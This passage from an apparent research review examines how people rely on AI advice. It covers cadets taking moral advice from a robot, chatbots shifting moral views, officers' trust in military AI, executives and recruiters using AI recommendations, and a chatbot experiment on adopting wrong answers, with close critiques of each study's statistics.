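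Eye-tracking would show whether a cadet looked at the label, but not whether the cadet considered it. Vision AI also puts its label right next to the object, so it may be hard to tell which one the cadet is looking at. In a future experiment, the researchers could move the label to the edge of the screen for some participants, though that would make it easier to overlook.

Participants could also think aloud while they watch. A cadet who says "it says rifle, but that's a lens" has considered the label and rejected it. A cadet who doesn't mention the label may still have noticed it, and having to talk may change how cadets decide. A simpler check is to ask cadets after the clip what the label was. Those who cannot answer either never read it or have forgotten it.

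None of these measures would show whether cadets would use a reliable label, because testing that requires varying the labels' accuracy. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest a system that is right 80% of the time, with random errors, and displays how confident the AI is in each label. Some cadets could work with that system and others with one that is right half the time. If the first group gave the labels more weight, that would show that cadets use labels when they are reliable. If the first group still gave them no weight, cadets would be rejecting or overlooking useful help.

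## Air Force cadets and three months of moral advice from a robot

The Australian cadets worked with their software for about 20 minutes, which is too short to show how a familiar adviser affects moral judgement. In *Robots in the moral loop*, 62 American cadets worked with an adviser for three months, and 41 of them had a robot adviser. However, the researchers describe moral advice only after the three months were over, on one dilemma in one sitting. About half the cadets changed their answer after the advice, and nearly all of those changed it again when the adviser recommended the opposite. The study is good evidence that a robot can sway a moral choice, but it cannot show what months of moral advice would do. Two chatbot experiments come closer to testing that, although they lasted only weeks.

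### The adviser and the dilemma

The cadets were 19 years old on average and taking a course in Military Strategic Studies. The US Air Force Academy's review board approved the research. The researchers randomly assigned each cadet a robot or a human as a "Socially Intelligent and Ethical Mission Assistant". The robot had a humanlike face on a white base and stood beside the mission displays in a command-and-control simulation. Both the robot and the human gathered intelligence, checked targets and analysed threats. The researchers do not report how often the cadets met their advisers or whether the advisers ever made mistakes.

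After a final simulation, each cadet answered a survey about an imaginary war. The dilemma came from Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*. In their version, one country can make another surrender sooner by bombing its civilians, and every four civilians killed save about six soldiers. The cadets chose from five options:

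| Option | Soldiers killed | Civilians killed | Total killed (roughly) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All | None | 6 million |
| 2 | Most | A minority | 6 million |
| 3 | Some | Some | 5 million |
| 4 | A minority | Most | 5 million |
| 5 | None | All | 4 million |

The survey had three steps:

1. The cadet chose an option without advice.
2. The adviser recommended, in writing, minimising total deaths, which meant option 5. The cadet chose again and explained the choice.
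3. The same adviser recommended minimising civilian deaths, which meant option 1. The cadet made a final choice and explained it.

Every cadet received advice, so the study had no unadvised control group and could only compare the robot with the human adviser. The researchers did not test the cadets' moral judgement before the three months began, and they report no trust scores from any stage.

### How the answers moved

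After the advice to minimise total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets advised by a robot (49%) and 10 of the 21 advised by a human (48%) changed their answer. The median answer moved from option 2 to option 3. If the options count as equal steps, the weight of advice is (3 − 2)/(5 − 2), or 0.33, which is close to the usual average for numerical estimates. After the advice to spare civilians, 34 cadets changed their answer, all towards sparing more civilians, and the median returned to option 2. Repeating the question without advice would be unlikely to move so many people one way and then the other.

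The published totals are enough to work out how many cadets took each path.

| Path | Cadets |
|---|---|
| Never changed their answer | 26 |
| Changed only after the advice to spare civilians | 6 |
| Changed after the advice to minimise deaths, then returned to their original answer | 16 |
| Changed after the advice to minimise deaths, but finally spared more civilians than at the start | 13 |
| Changed after the advice to minimise deaths, and finally spared fewer civilians than at the start | 1 |

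Thirty cadets changed their answer after the advice to minimise deaths, and 14 of them did not return to their original answer. The researchers describe these 14 as having integrated the advice into a lasting change. But 13 of them ended up sparing more civilians than at the start, so their final answers did not reflect the advice. By the end of the survey, the advice had a visible effect on one of the 62 cadets.

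The researchers call the return a "moral rebound", in which people go along with an adviser and then reassert their own values. The 16 cadets who returned to their exact starting point fit this description. The 19 who ended up sparing more civilians than they had at the start fit it less well, and may instead have leaned towards the adviser's latest recommendation. All the cadets received the two recommendations in the same order, so the study cannot separate these explanations. If half of them had received the advice to spare civilians first, the researchers could have checked whether people rebound from that too.

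Some cadets may also have wanted to please the researchers. The survey's purpose was easy to guess, because the adviser recommended one thing and then the opposite, and the same question followed each time. One cadet, using the adviser's acronym, wrote, "I adjusted my answer to follow the SIEMA's request of minimizing death".

The paper concludes that robots can influence moral judgements as effectively as humans. The two groups responded almost identically, but they were small, so the difference between their rates of change has a margin of error of about 26 percentage points. The researchers planned equivalence tests, which check whether a difference is too small to matter, but published no results from them. The robot gave its advice as text, so the study provides little evidence about the persuasive effect of a face or a voice.

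### The reasons cadets gave

Two raters sorted the cadets' written explanations by theme. The table shows the share of cadets who mentioned each theme, first after the advice to minimise deaths and then after the advice to spare civilians.

| Theme | Robot adviser | Human adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Minimising total deaths | 49% → 22% | 43% → 38% |
| Protecting civilians | 34% → 59% | 29% → 52% |
| Soldiers' duty to bear the risk | 15% → 29% | 14% → 29% |
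| Trust in the adviser | 20% → 10% | 14% → 10% |

The cadets' stated reasons varied with their answers, but this does not show that the adviser changed how they reasoned. The cadets gave no reasons before they received advice, so their later reasons cannot be compared with earlier ones. People who have just chosen the option with the fewest deaths also tend to cite the number of deaths, whatever led them to choose it.

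The drop in comments about trust is weaker evidence than the paper suggests. The theme covered distrust as well as trust, so fewer mentions need not mean less trust. The researchers report the drop as statistically significant, using McNemar's test:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Here b is the number of cadets who stopped mentioning a theme and c is the number who started. Mentions of trust fell from 11 cadets to 6, so b − c is 5. The largest possible result is 16/5, or 3.2, which occurs when c is zero. A result must reach 3.84 to be significant, and the paper reports 7.11, which is impossible with these counts. The reported values for minimising deaths and protecting civilians are also too high for the counts, although those two changes are large enough that they may well be real.

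"I do not trust the morals of a computer," one cadet commented. One called the human adviser an idiot, but nobody questioned whether he was capable of moral reasoning. Doubts about the robot's morals did not make its advice measurably less influential, so here too stated trust did not match behaviour. Another cadet could not remember who the human adviser was, so three months of teamwork may have meant little to some of them.

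### What a longer study could test

The researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell how much the three months affected the results. Researchers could test for habituation in a study of that length by posing similar dilemmas at the start, middle and end. People who had grown used to the adviser would give its recommendations more weight over time, a change that a single session cannot show.

A long study could also show how people respond to an adviser's mistakes or misconduct, if the researchers control when these happen. *The Effect of AI Teammate Ethicality on Trust Outcomes and Individual Performance* describes a small study of this kind. Two people worked through three missions with an AI teammate secretly played by a person. The teammate acted either ethically or unethically, and the researchers measured trust after each mission. Unethical actions affected nearly all the measures of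 trust. In a moral-advice study, researchers would also want to know whether people began to discount the adviser's recommendations or copy its conduct.

Researchers must test a person later without the adviser to find out whether the person's own standards have changed. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this with two chatbots in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*. One chatbot argued from moral rules (deontology), such as a ban on harming the innocent, and the other argued from the best overall outcome (utilitarianism). Participants judged 20 dilemmas alone, discussed the same dilemmas with one of the chatbots a week later, and judged them alone again two weeks after that.

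Each chatbot moved people towards its own principle. Immediately after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in their regard for rules and by 0.98 in their regard for outcomes. Two weeks later the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73. The first had shrunk by about two fifths and the second by about a quarter, although Lyu and colleagues call the decay slight. Participants faced the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered their answers.

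Some evidence suggests that the chatbots' influence carried over to new questions. In a second experiment, 274 Americans discussed the dilemmas with a chatbot or judged them alone, then rated 11 proposed policies, such as mandatory vaccination, that the chatbots had not been set up to discuss. The rule-based chatbot increased people's regard for rules, and this increase was associated with less support for nearly all the policies. The outcome-based chatbot had no such effect. These findings come from a statistical model linking the conversations, moral leanings and policy ratings. Participants rated the policies straight after the dilemmas, so the experiment does not show that the influence lasts.

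Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, also found a lasting effect. Their 53 participants rated the immorality of everyday wrongs, such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative, on a nine-point scale. They then discussed four cases with a chatbot instructed to change their rating and four with a neutral one. When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 about two weeks later. The researchers describe the effect as growing, but the difference between 7.0 and 6.8 is not statistically significant.

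Ratings of the cases that participants discussed with the neutral chatbot hardly changed, so repeating the question was probably not the cause. This comparison is limited, however, because the persuasive chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, and unusually high or low ratings tend to drift that way anyway. The neutral cases started near the middle and had less room to drift. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that ruled out drift as the explanation.

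The chatbot results are consistent with the cadets' quick reversal. Lyu and colleagues' participants had about 49 exchanges each with a chatbot whose advice followed one principle throughout, whereas the cadets read a single recommendation and then its opposite. Nobody knows how long the cadets' first change would have lasted if the adviser had not reversed its recommendation.

A study lasting a whole term would lose participants. Lyu and colleagues lost 34 of their 160 recruits within three weeks, and people who dislike the adviser may be the most likely to leave. *Robots in the moral loop* gives no dropout figures. Cadets also mature and take ethics lessons, which could make them more protective of civilians whatever the adviser recommends. Maturation could easily explain a change over three months, though not one within a single survey. Researchers would need a comparison group of cadets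 who take the same course but whose adviser never gives moral advice.

### Measuring influence when no answer is agreed

The overreliance rate does not apply where no answer is agreed, but the law may rule out some answers to the war dilemma. Guzmán and colleagues note that the Geneva rules prohibit deliberate attacks on civilians. If the cadets' version kept the bombing, the adviser was recommending a war crime when it told them to minimise total deaths, and a military instructor could fairly count every move towards option 5 as an error. Error rates would still work for questions that the law settles, but not for those it leaves open, such as how much extra risk soldiers should accept to protect civilians.

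When a question has no settled answer, researchers can still measure how far people's ratings move. Teng and colleagues' persuasion index divides the change in a person's rating by their first rating, and counts the change as positive if it goes in the direction the chatbot promoted. The index does not show whether the person was manipulated or heard a good argument.

Lyu and colleagues' method also shows which concern has changed. Ten of their dilemmas involve a harm that does more good than it costs, and ten a similar harm that does not. Regard for outcomes (U) and regard for rules (D) are then:

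U = share of unhelpful harms rejected − share of helpful harms rejected

D = share of helpful harms rejected / (1 − U)

Someone who rejects nine of the ten unhelpful harms and six of the ten helpful ones has a U of 0.3 and a D of 0.86. If, after talking to a chatbot, they still reject nine unhelpful harms but only three helpful ones, U doubles to 0.6 while D falls only to 0.75. The main change is that they care more about outcomes. The cadets' five-point scale could not distinguish that change from a weaker commitment to the rule.

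Another approach is to check whether a person's answers are consistent with each other. Guzmán and colleagues gave people 21 versions of the war dilemma with different numbers of lives at stake. Someone who would sacrifice every civilian when each death saves 1.5 soldiers, but none when each saves five, is being inconsistent, whatever one thinks of either answer. People's judgements, including many compromises, largely met a strict standard of consistency. The cadet study used only one version, so it could not show whether the advice made the cadets' judgements more or less consistent. Even a consistency test would not detect whether an adviser had replaced one consistent outlook with another.

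An instructor could also compare decisions with principles that cadets wrote down before the course. A cadet who wrote "never target civilians" and later chose option 4 on the adviser's recommendation would have to explain the change, since people sometimes have good reason to revise a principle. Raters who do not know what the adviser recommended could grade the explanation on whether it deals with the strongest objection and applies the same principle to other cases. A cadet could simply repeat a good argument from the adviser, so the cadet should also have to justify a decision on a new case without the adviser.

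Cadets' grades should not come from the AI that advises them. Bartelt (2026), in *Cadets work with software using Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, describes training software at West Point that gives tactical decisions an ethical score. Such a score may be useful feedback, but if the same software also advised the cadets, their scores would improve as they learned to agree with it.

*The Influence of Spatial Distance and Trade-Off Salience on Ethical Decision-Making* points out that real decisions do not come with the clear-cut death tolls for soldiers and civilians that all these dilemmas provide. In an operation, the casualty estimates may come from the same DSS as the recommendation, and a commander who accepts the estimates without question may have little left to decide.

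## Senior officers and company executives taking AI advice

Rank and experience do not reliably stop people from trusting AI advice too much or too little. In one experiment, experienced recruiters followed AI advice less readily than their colleagues, which helped them when the AI was weak but hurt them when it was good. In another, senior executives trusted advice more when it came from an AI than when it came from a person. Researchers know much less about senior officers, because the main study asked how far they would trust various AI systems but gave them no advice to act on.

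### The war-college survey

In October 2023, Lushenko surveyed officers attending the US Army and Naval War Colleges, the group from which the American military draws its generals and admirals (*AI, trust, and the war room*, 2026). Most respondents were between 36 and 55. Lushenko's earlier article on the survey, *Trust but Verify* (Modern War Institute), reports that nearly 100 officers gave usable answers and that they were a convenience sample, which does not represent the military as a whole.

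The survey was a conjoint experiment, which used ratings to estimate how much each feature of a scenario mattered. The choice modelling in the Australian study made the same kind of estimate from decisions.

1. The officer imagined a large war in which the US Army adopts a new AI technology against an enemy of similar strength.
2. The survey described the technology by nine features, and a computer picked each of them at random.
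3. The officer rated their trust in it from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust).
4. The officer did this nine times, with a new combination each time.

Four features described the technology: its platform (ground, air or space), purpose, precision and degree of human control. Three described its results: civilians killed, soldiers saved and contribution to the mission. The last two were the regulation that applied and another country that had adopted the same technology.

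Because the features varied at random, scenarios with a fully autonomous system had, on average, the same mix of other features as scenarios with a partly autonomous one. The difference between their average ratings is therefore the effect of autonomy, which statisticians call its average marginal component effect. Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, on which one step of the original scale equals 0.25.

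| Change in the scenario | Effect on trust |
|---|---|
| Highest number of civilian deaths instead of 0–2 | −0.31 |
| Maximum precision instead of moderate | +0.11 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 |
| Full autonomy instead of partial | −0.09 |
| Intelligence collection instead of strikes | +0.07 |
| High contribution to the mission instead of medium | +0.05 |

Civilian deaths moved the average rating by more than one step, while every other change in the table moved it by less than half a step. The officers also gave lower ratings to systems that saved very few soldiers. Neither the platform nor the other country made a clear difference, even when that country was China or Russia.

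The method's main advantage is that it reveals trade-offs people may not admit when asked directly. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." But the estimates in the table suggest that a fully autonomous system with maximum precision would get about the same rating as a partly autonomous one with moderate precision. This holds only on average, because full autonomy reduced trust much more when the system carried out strikes.

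Two of Lushenko's conclusions need qualifying. He emphasises international oversight, but average trust was 0.67 with international regulation and 0.66 with American regulation. The officers seem to have wanted some oversight and cared little who provided it. He also describes them as sceptical of AI. Yet average trust was about 0.65, or 3.6 on the original scale, which is on the trusting side of neutral. It fell below neutral, to 0.47, when the civilian toll was highest. (The average depends on the mix of good and bad scenarios in the survey, so it is a poor guide to how officers feel about AI in general.)

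A month later, Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains future officers at American universities. The cadets trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept an imprecise system, especially if it contributed a lot to the mission. Experience may have taught the senior officers to expect more of AI, but they were also a generation older, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of rank from that of age.

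### From a rating to a decision

Lushenko defines trust as a decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably, but his survey collected only ratings. The officers received no recommendation, so nobody can calculate rates of overreliance or underreliance from their answers.

The scenarios also stated the outcome. An officer who reads that a system killed two civilians and saved 200 soldiers has good reason to trust it, but a commander deciding whether to follow a recommendation does not yet know what will happen. A general preference for precise, well-regulated systems is of limited help in judging whether that particular recommendation is sound.

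Lushenko writes that his results contradict earlier claims that service members defer to machines uncritically. The results show that officers distinguish between systems when answering a survey, but deference happens when people have to make decisions, often while tired and short of time. He acknowledges that the survey did not reproduce the stress or lack of sleep of a real crisis.

It is also unclear how much the survey concerns advice. The 2026 article is about AI in strategic deliberations, such as debates over whether to use force, while the earlier one presents the same survey as a study of weapons and other machines on the battlefield. The scenario fits the earlier description better because it involves an army technology with a ground, air or space platform. Lushenko argues that senior officers probably apply the same criteria at every level of war, and suggests that researchers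 who disagree repeat the survey with explicitly strategic scenarios.

### Executives with an AI adviser

Studies of business leaders come closer to measuring behaviour. Keding and Meissner (2021), in *Managerial overreliance on AI-augmented decision-making processes*, gave 150 senior executives a written scenario about investing in research and development. AI advice had a positive effect on the executives' choices and raised their opinion of the decision's quality. The executives found the AI more trustworthy than a human adviser and believed using it made the process more structured.

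Shandler and colleagues found the opposite among Israeli soldiers, who preferred intelligence from human officers. The soldiers' decision could kill civilians, while the other could only lose money, and people may be readier to accept an AI's judgement about money.

As with the Israeli soldiers, the executives' preference for one source does not show that they judged badly, although Keding and Meissner call their behaviour overreliance. The investment was imaginary, so there was no outcome to test their decisions against. The experiment also predates ChatGPT, so executives who now use chatbots every day might respond differently.

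*AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) describes a later experiment in which the task did have a correct answer. More than 300 managers and executives looked at a recent price chart for the chip maker Nvidia and privately forecast its share price a month ahead. They were then randomly assigned either to discuss the share in small groups or to consult ChatGPT, with instructions not to talk to their peers. Those who used ChatGPT made more optimistic and less accurate forecasts and were more overconfident.

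ChatGPT may have passed on a bias of its own. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) had language models forecast short-term returns from past returns and price charts. The forecasts extended trends for longer than they last, were too optimistic, and had margins of error that were too narrow. Nvidia's price had risen steeply before the experiment, so a model with this bias would have encouraged optimism. Chen and colleagues did not test how people respond to such forecasts.

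The experiment is a narrow test of executive judgement. All the participants forecast the price of the same share, Nvidia, so the optimists would have been more accurate if it had risen far enough. One group also worked with other people while the other worked alone, which means the source of advice was not the only difference between them. Peers may have restrained each other's optimism, in which case part of the gap between the groups reflects the benefit of discussion rather than harm from ChatGPT.

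### Managers revising a plan

*Beyond Black Boxes* avoids the second problem because it includes people who reconsidered their answers without help. In December 2024, 976 managers wrote a plan for a profitable start-up that would halve restaurant food waste within five years. They estimated the plan's chance of success, then revised both the plan and the estimate. About a third worked alone, about a third could consult the language model GPT-4o, and the rest used a system of three specialised AI assistants built on the same model. Two experts graded every plan without knowing who had used AI.

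Managers who worked alone raised their estimate by about five percentage points just by revising the plan. The table shows how many more percentage points the estimates rose with AI, alongside the experts' view of the same plans.

| Help with the revision | Manager's own estimate | Experts' estimate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +1.7 | +6.2 |
| Three AI assistants | +3.3 | −0.9 |

(The −0.9 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the +1.7 only just misses the usual threshold for significance.)

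GPT-4o improved managers' plans more than it raised their optimism, so there is little sign that it misled them. The specialised system made managers more optimistic without improving their plans on average. Both systems also raised managers' confidence in their reasoning by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, so confidence is a poor signal of whether an AI has helped.

Experienced managers wrote better plans with the specialised system and did not become overconfident, while highly educated participants, such as those with doctorates, became more confident without improving. This is some of the best evidence that practical experience can help people use AI advice well. But the researchers call the experiment exploratory, and they found these patterns by dividing the sample into smaller groups, which makes chance results more likely. The participants came from Prolific, a website for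 paid research volunteers, and averaged four years of managerial experience, so the results are weak evidence about people who run large organisations.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

In the working paper *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether a more accurate AI can lead to worse decisions by making people careless. He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and decide whether to interview each applicant, based only on mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's skills, so he knew which decisions were correct.

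Some recruiters worked without AI, and the others received recommendations that were right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or always. Those with AI read in their instructions how accurate it was. The recruiters practised on 12 applications, learning after each whether they had been right, and then judged 32 more without feedback.

Recruiters with the 75% AI spent more time on each application, followed the AI less often and made somewhat better decisions than those with the 85% AI. Dell'Acqua explains this with a mathematical model. The recruiter can trust the AI's signal or make the effort to check the application, and checks only if

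C < P < 1 − C

where P is the probability, given the AI's signal, that the applicant is good enough, and C is the cost of checking as a share of the value of a correct decision. If C is 0.2, the recruiter checks when P is between 20% and 80%, and otherwise follows the AI. A more accurate AI more often gives a P close to 0 or 1, so the recruiter checks less. The next table works through three cases, assuming that C is 0.2 and half the applicants are good enough.

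| AI alone is right | Recruiter checks | Recruiter with AI is right |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 90% of applications | 99% |
| 82% | 39% of applications | 96% |
| 94% | 12% of applications | 98% |

The AI in the middle row produces the worst decisions, because it discourages checking and still makes a fair number of mistakes.

In the model, a recruiter who checks always finds the right answer. Dell'Acqua says he assumed this for simplicity and that the same tension would remain without it. But the assumption matters a great deal for what an organisation should do, because real recruiters were often wrong. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, reads the paper's results as showing that recruiters were 72.3% accurate without AI, 75.4% with the weaker AI and 74.4% with the better one.

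If Collins's reading is right, the recruiters with the better AI would have done best by following it every time and scoring 85%. They scored 74.4%, so they must have overruled correct recommendations in more than a tenth of the applications. They may have paid less attention than the other group, but their larger problem was relying on the AI too little. Dell'Acqua notes that his model leaves out the case of an overconfident person who gives too little weight to a more accurate AI. That case seems to describe his recruiters quite well.

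The main result is also fragile, because the one-percentage-point gap between the two groups is not statistically significant. It becomes significant only on a second measure, which gives more credit for correct decisions made with confidence. Collins points out that the instructions described the better AI more warmly in several ways, so the wording may have affected recruiters as much as the stated accuracy did. He doubts the difference in accuracy would appear in a repeat of the experiment, but he is more optimistic about the differences in time and effort.

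Experienced recruiters did better than less experienced ones with the weaker AI, but worse with the 85% AI and worse still with the perfect one. Rejecting the perfect AI's advice could only make their decisions worse, and they had been told in the instructions that it was always right. Experience seems to have made recruiters more reluctant to follow advice in general, although the results with the weaker AI suggest that experienced recruiters could also spot some of its mistakes. The measure of experience was crude because it relied on whether recruiters agreed that they had considerable experience, and 72% did.

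Experience helped modestly in another profession. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with members of the public on tutoring decisions. When participants saw only the AI's suggestion and it was wrong, 66% of the tutors' answers were wrong, compared with 76% of the public's. When the AI added written reasons, the two groups no longer differed significantly. These percentages include answers that would have been wrong without the AI, so they overstate how often it misled people.

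Leaders who resist AI advice may be relying on poor judgement of their own. Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher (2025), in *Rationalizing Firm Forecasts*, paid more than 6,000 American firms for accurate forecasts of their own sales over five years. The forecasts were poor, biased in predictable ways and far too precise, particularly at smaller firms.

### What is particular to leaders

In nearly all these experiments, one person received advice directly from a machine and faced no lasting consequences. Leaders usually work in other conditions, and most of what researchers say about those conditions is untested argument.

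The advice a leader receives has normally passed through staff, who may have used AI to prepare it. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, gives an example in which nobody makes an obvious mistake. An analyst writes a careful assessment, an AI system summarises it accurately, a manager turns the summary into a briefing, and an executive approves the recommendation. Along the way, the assumptions and doubts in the analyst's assessment become less prominent or disappear, which Hill calls qualification attrition. This leaves the executive without the grounds needed to judge the recommendation, a shortfall Hill calls the formation–authorisation gap.

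If a caveat had an 80% chance of surviving each of three rewrites, it would reach the executive only about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). The 80% figure is invented, and Hill's paper is theoretical, with no data of its own. Hill accepts that staffs lost caveats long before AI, but argues that AI makes it faster and easier to produce and recombine analyses that look complete. Asking staff for more detail would not necessarily help, because a long report can bury important doubts that a short summary could keep.

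The usual measures of reliance cannot detect this problem. A leader who approves such a briefing may not know that an AI had any part in it, as with the commanders who nearly boarded the Chinese cargo ship.

The closest thing to a measurement comes from banking. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, worked with a large European savings bank to compare investment advice from an AI alone with advice on which a human banker had the final say. The banker's involvement did not lower the quality of the advice. So a person between the AI and the decision-maker does not necessarily make the advice worse. But the recipients were bank customers, and military or corporate staff may rewrite a recommendation many times before anyone acts on it.

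Leaders also answer for the result, and Lushenko argues that they could face anything from censure to removal if they followed a machine's recommendations and the war failed. Fear of blame might make leaders check the AI's advice more carefully, but it might also make them follow it for protection, as the Canadian judges did with risk tools they distrusted. The executives in Keding and Meissner's study thought AI made a decision more structured, which could be part of its appeal to someone who expects to be questioned later.

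The war-college survey offers one piece of weak evidence about blame. Officers who favoured congressional approval for military AI trusted it more, by 0.14 on the scale from 0 to 1, and Lushenko suggests that such approval may help shield commanders when things go wrong. The estimate is not statistically significant by the usual standard, and he did not vary congressional approval in the experiment, so it may reflect other differences between the officers. Dell'Acqua's recruiters could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy, a much smaller stake than an officer's command.

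These experiments also gave faster feedback than many leadership decisions do. Recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment learned immediately whether each practice decision was right, and the executives could check Nvidia's share price after a month. An executive who approves a research programme may wait years for the result, and even then cannot see how the rejected option would have turned out. This makes it harder for leaders to learn when to trust an adviser. Feedback alone is not enough, however, since the firms in Bloom and colleagues' study knew their past sales and still forecast badly.

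A leader's habits with AI may matter most for their effect on subordinates. Lushenko argues that leaders set the norms for how subordinates adopt AI, and cites research suggesting that people sometimes trust AI because they have watched others use it. A commander who approves every recommendation without question could teach staff that checking is unnecessary, and one who mocks the software could teach them to ignore it even when it is right. None of the studies above measured this effect. Researchers could do so by having junior officers watch a commander either question an AI's recommendation or accept it at once, then comparing how often each group follows right and wrong advice.

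## Reasoning with a chatbot, and judgement once the tool is removed

Most of the advisers described so far gave a label, a forecast or a short recommendation and left the reasoning to the person, but a chatbot can do the reasoning too. In experiments at the University of Pennsylvania, people with a chatbot did much better than people working alone when the chatbot was right and much worse when it was wrong, although they adopted its mistakes less often than press accounts suggest. Using AI may also make people worse at working without it. The best evidence on this comes from doctors, but the two main studies had conflicting results.

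### Seven questions with a tempting wrong answer

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) used seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each has a wrong answer that comes to mind quickly and a right one that takes some thought. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

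The first experiment tested 359 people in a university laboratory. Of these, 121 worked alone, and the other 238 had a chatbot built on GPT-4o beside every question, which they could consult as much as they liked or not at all. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each question, with a short explanation.

Participants opened the chat on slightly more than half of the questions. People working alone got 45.8% of their answers right. People with a chatbot got 71.0% right when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. The last two percentages include questions on which they didn't open the chat.

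The experiment didn't record people's first answers, so it has no true overreliance or underreliance rate, but comparing the groups gives a rough equivalent. Out of 100 questions, people working alone would get about 46 right. With access to a chatbot that gave wrong answers, they would get about 14 fewer right, a drop of nearly a third. With access to one that gave right answers, they would correct about 25 of their 54 mistakes. Most of the remaining mistakes probably came from questions on which people never opened the chat, because those who did open it followed right answers 92.7% of the time.

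Participants could check the chatbot's answer with simple arithmetic, so contrary evidence was available to them, as Jovchevski and colleagues' test for automation bias requires. But a chatbot would normally get such questions right, and participants had little reason to suspect this one until they noticed a mistake.

The chatbot raised people's confidence more than their accuracy. Those who had it rated their confidence at 77.0 out of 100 on average, compared with 65.3 for those working alone, while their accuracy over all questions was 51%, compared with 46%. People who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot were not significantly less confident. In the third experiment, participants rated their confidence after every question, and they were as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right. They were still somewhat more likely to be right when they felt more confident.

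### What the "three-quarters" is a share of

Slashdot's *'Cognitive Surrender' Leads AI Users To Abandon Logical Thinking, Research Finds* quotes an Ars Technica report that participants accepted faulty AI reasoning 73.2% of the time, across "over 9,500 individual trials". The percentage is in Shaw and Nave's paper, but it covers far fewer trials, because they counted only those in which the chatbot was wrong and the participant had opened the chat.

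The three experiments, with a small extra online sample, produced 9,593 trials, of which 1,969 had no chatbot. The chatbot was wrong in about half of the rest, or some 3,800, and participants opened the chat in roughly 2,000 of those. If they followed it in 73.2% of these 2,000 trials, they adopted a wrong answer in about 1,500. That is roughly four in ten of the trials in which the chatbot was wrong, and 15% of all trials. Futurism's *Just Giving Up* uses the first experiment's figure of 79.8%, which also covers only trials in which participants opened the chat, but it quotes the researchers' statement that the figure refers to "chat-engaged trials".

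Even with the correct total, the percentage does not show how often the chatbot misled people. Its wrong answers were the tempting ones, which many people give without help. Someone who thought "10 cents", opened the chat and read "10 cents" counts among the 73.2%. The older way of counting overreliance has the same problem. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm, because it compares people with the chatbot to similar people without it.

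Shaw and Nave use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They reserve "cognitive offloading" for cases in which the person keeps thinking, which is narrower than the usual meaning. But their data consist of answers, so they cannot tell how much scrutiny came before each one. A participant who checked the chatbot's explanation carefully but missed the flaw counts as having surrendered, just like one who copied the answer at once.

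### Time limits, payment and feedback

The second experiment tested 485 people, some in the laboratory and some online. Each person answered seven questions, six with the chatbot and one, placed at random, without it. About half had only 30 seconds for each question, and the researchers counted a missed deadline as a wrong answer.

The time limit made people less accurate but no more dependent on the chatbot. With the limit, they opened the chat on 49.9% of questions and followed its wrong answers 72.3% of the time. Without it, the figures were 53.9% and 74.6%. Similarly, the pathology experts did not give up correct evaluations more often under time pressure. In the pooled data, however, people who rejected a wrong answer were less likely to find the right one themselves when they had a time limit.

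In Shaw and Nave's pooled data, the time limit lowered scores by 13.5 percentage points both without a chatbot and with an accurate one. The accurate chatbot raised scores but did not reduce the effect of the time limit, although Shaw and Nave describe it as a buffer against time pressure. People who used it did better with 30 seconds than people working alone did with unlimited time. Frequent users' scores fell less under the time limit than those of people who seldom opened the chat, but they had chosen how often to use it and may have differed in other ways.

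In the third experiment, some of the 450 online participants received 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after every question whether they had been right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, at 92.2% against 87.6%. So they had not simply become suspicious. Putting these rates into the formula for d′ gives a discrimination score of 1.22 with payment and feedback and 0.31 without. (The scores are not comparable with a normal d′, because they include cases in which the person already agreed with the chatbot.)

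The paid participants also reasoned better on the question with no chatbot, getting 64.2% right while the others got 42.4%. Someone who can solve a problem is more likely to notice a wrong solution. Because payment and feedback always came together, the experiment cannot show which mattered. The feedback also gave participants prompt proof that the chatbot was often wrong, which ordinary users rarely get.

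### When rejecting an answer takes more work

The International AI Safety Report 2026 cites an experiment in which people corrected an AI's errors less often when correcting took more effort. For that experiment, reported in *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 American crowdworkers to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Each person saw ten tables, each with a figure that was correct "according to the AI", and marked each figure correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the AI's suggestions themselves. Half of the participants also had to type in the right figure whenever they marked one incorrect.

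The researchers scored the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong suggestion. People who had to type the right value rejected fewer suggestions, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, but this difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for participants' characteristics. The paper's abstract mentions the missed errors but not the gain in accuracy.

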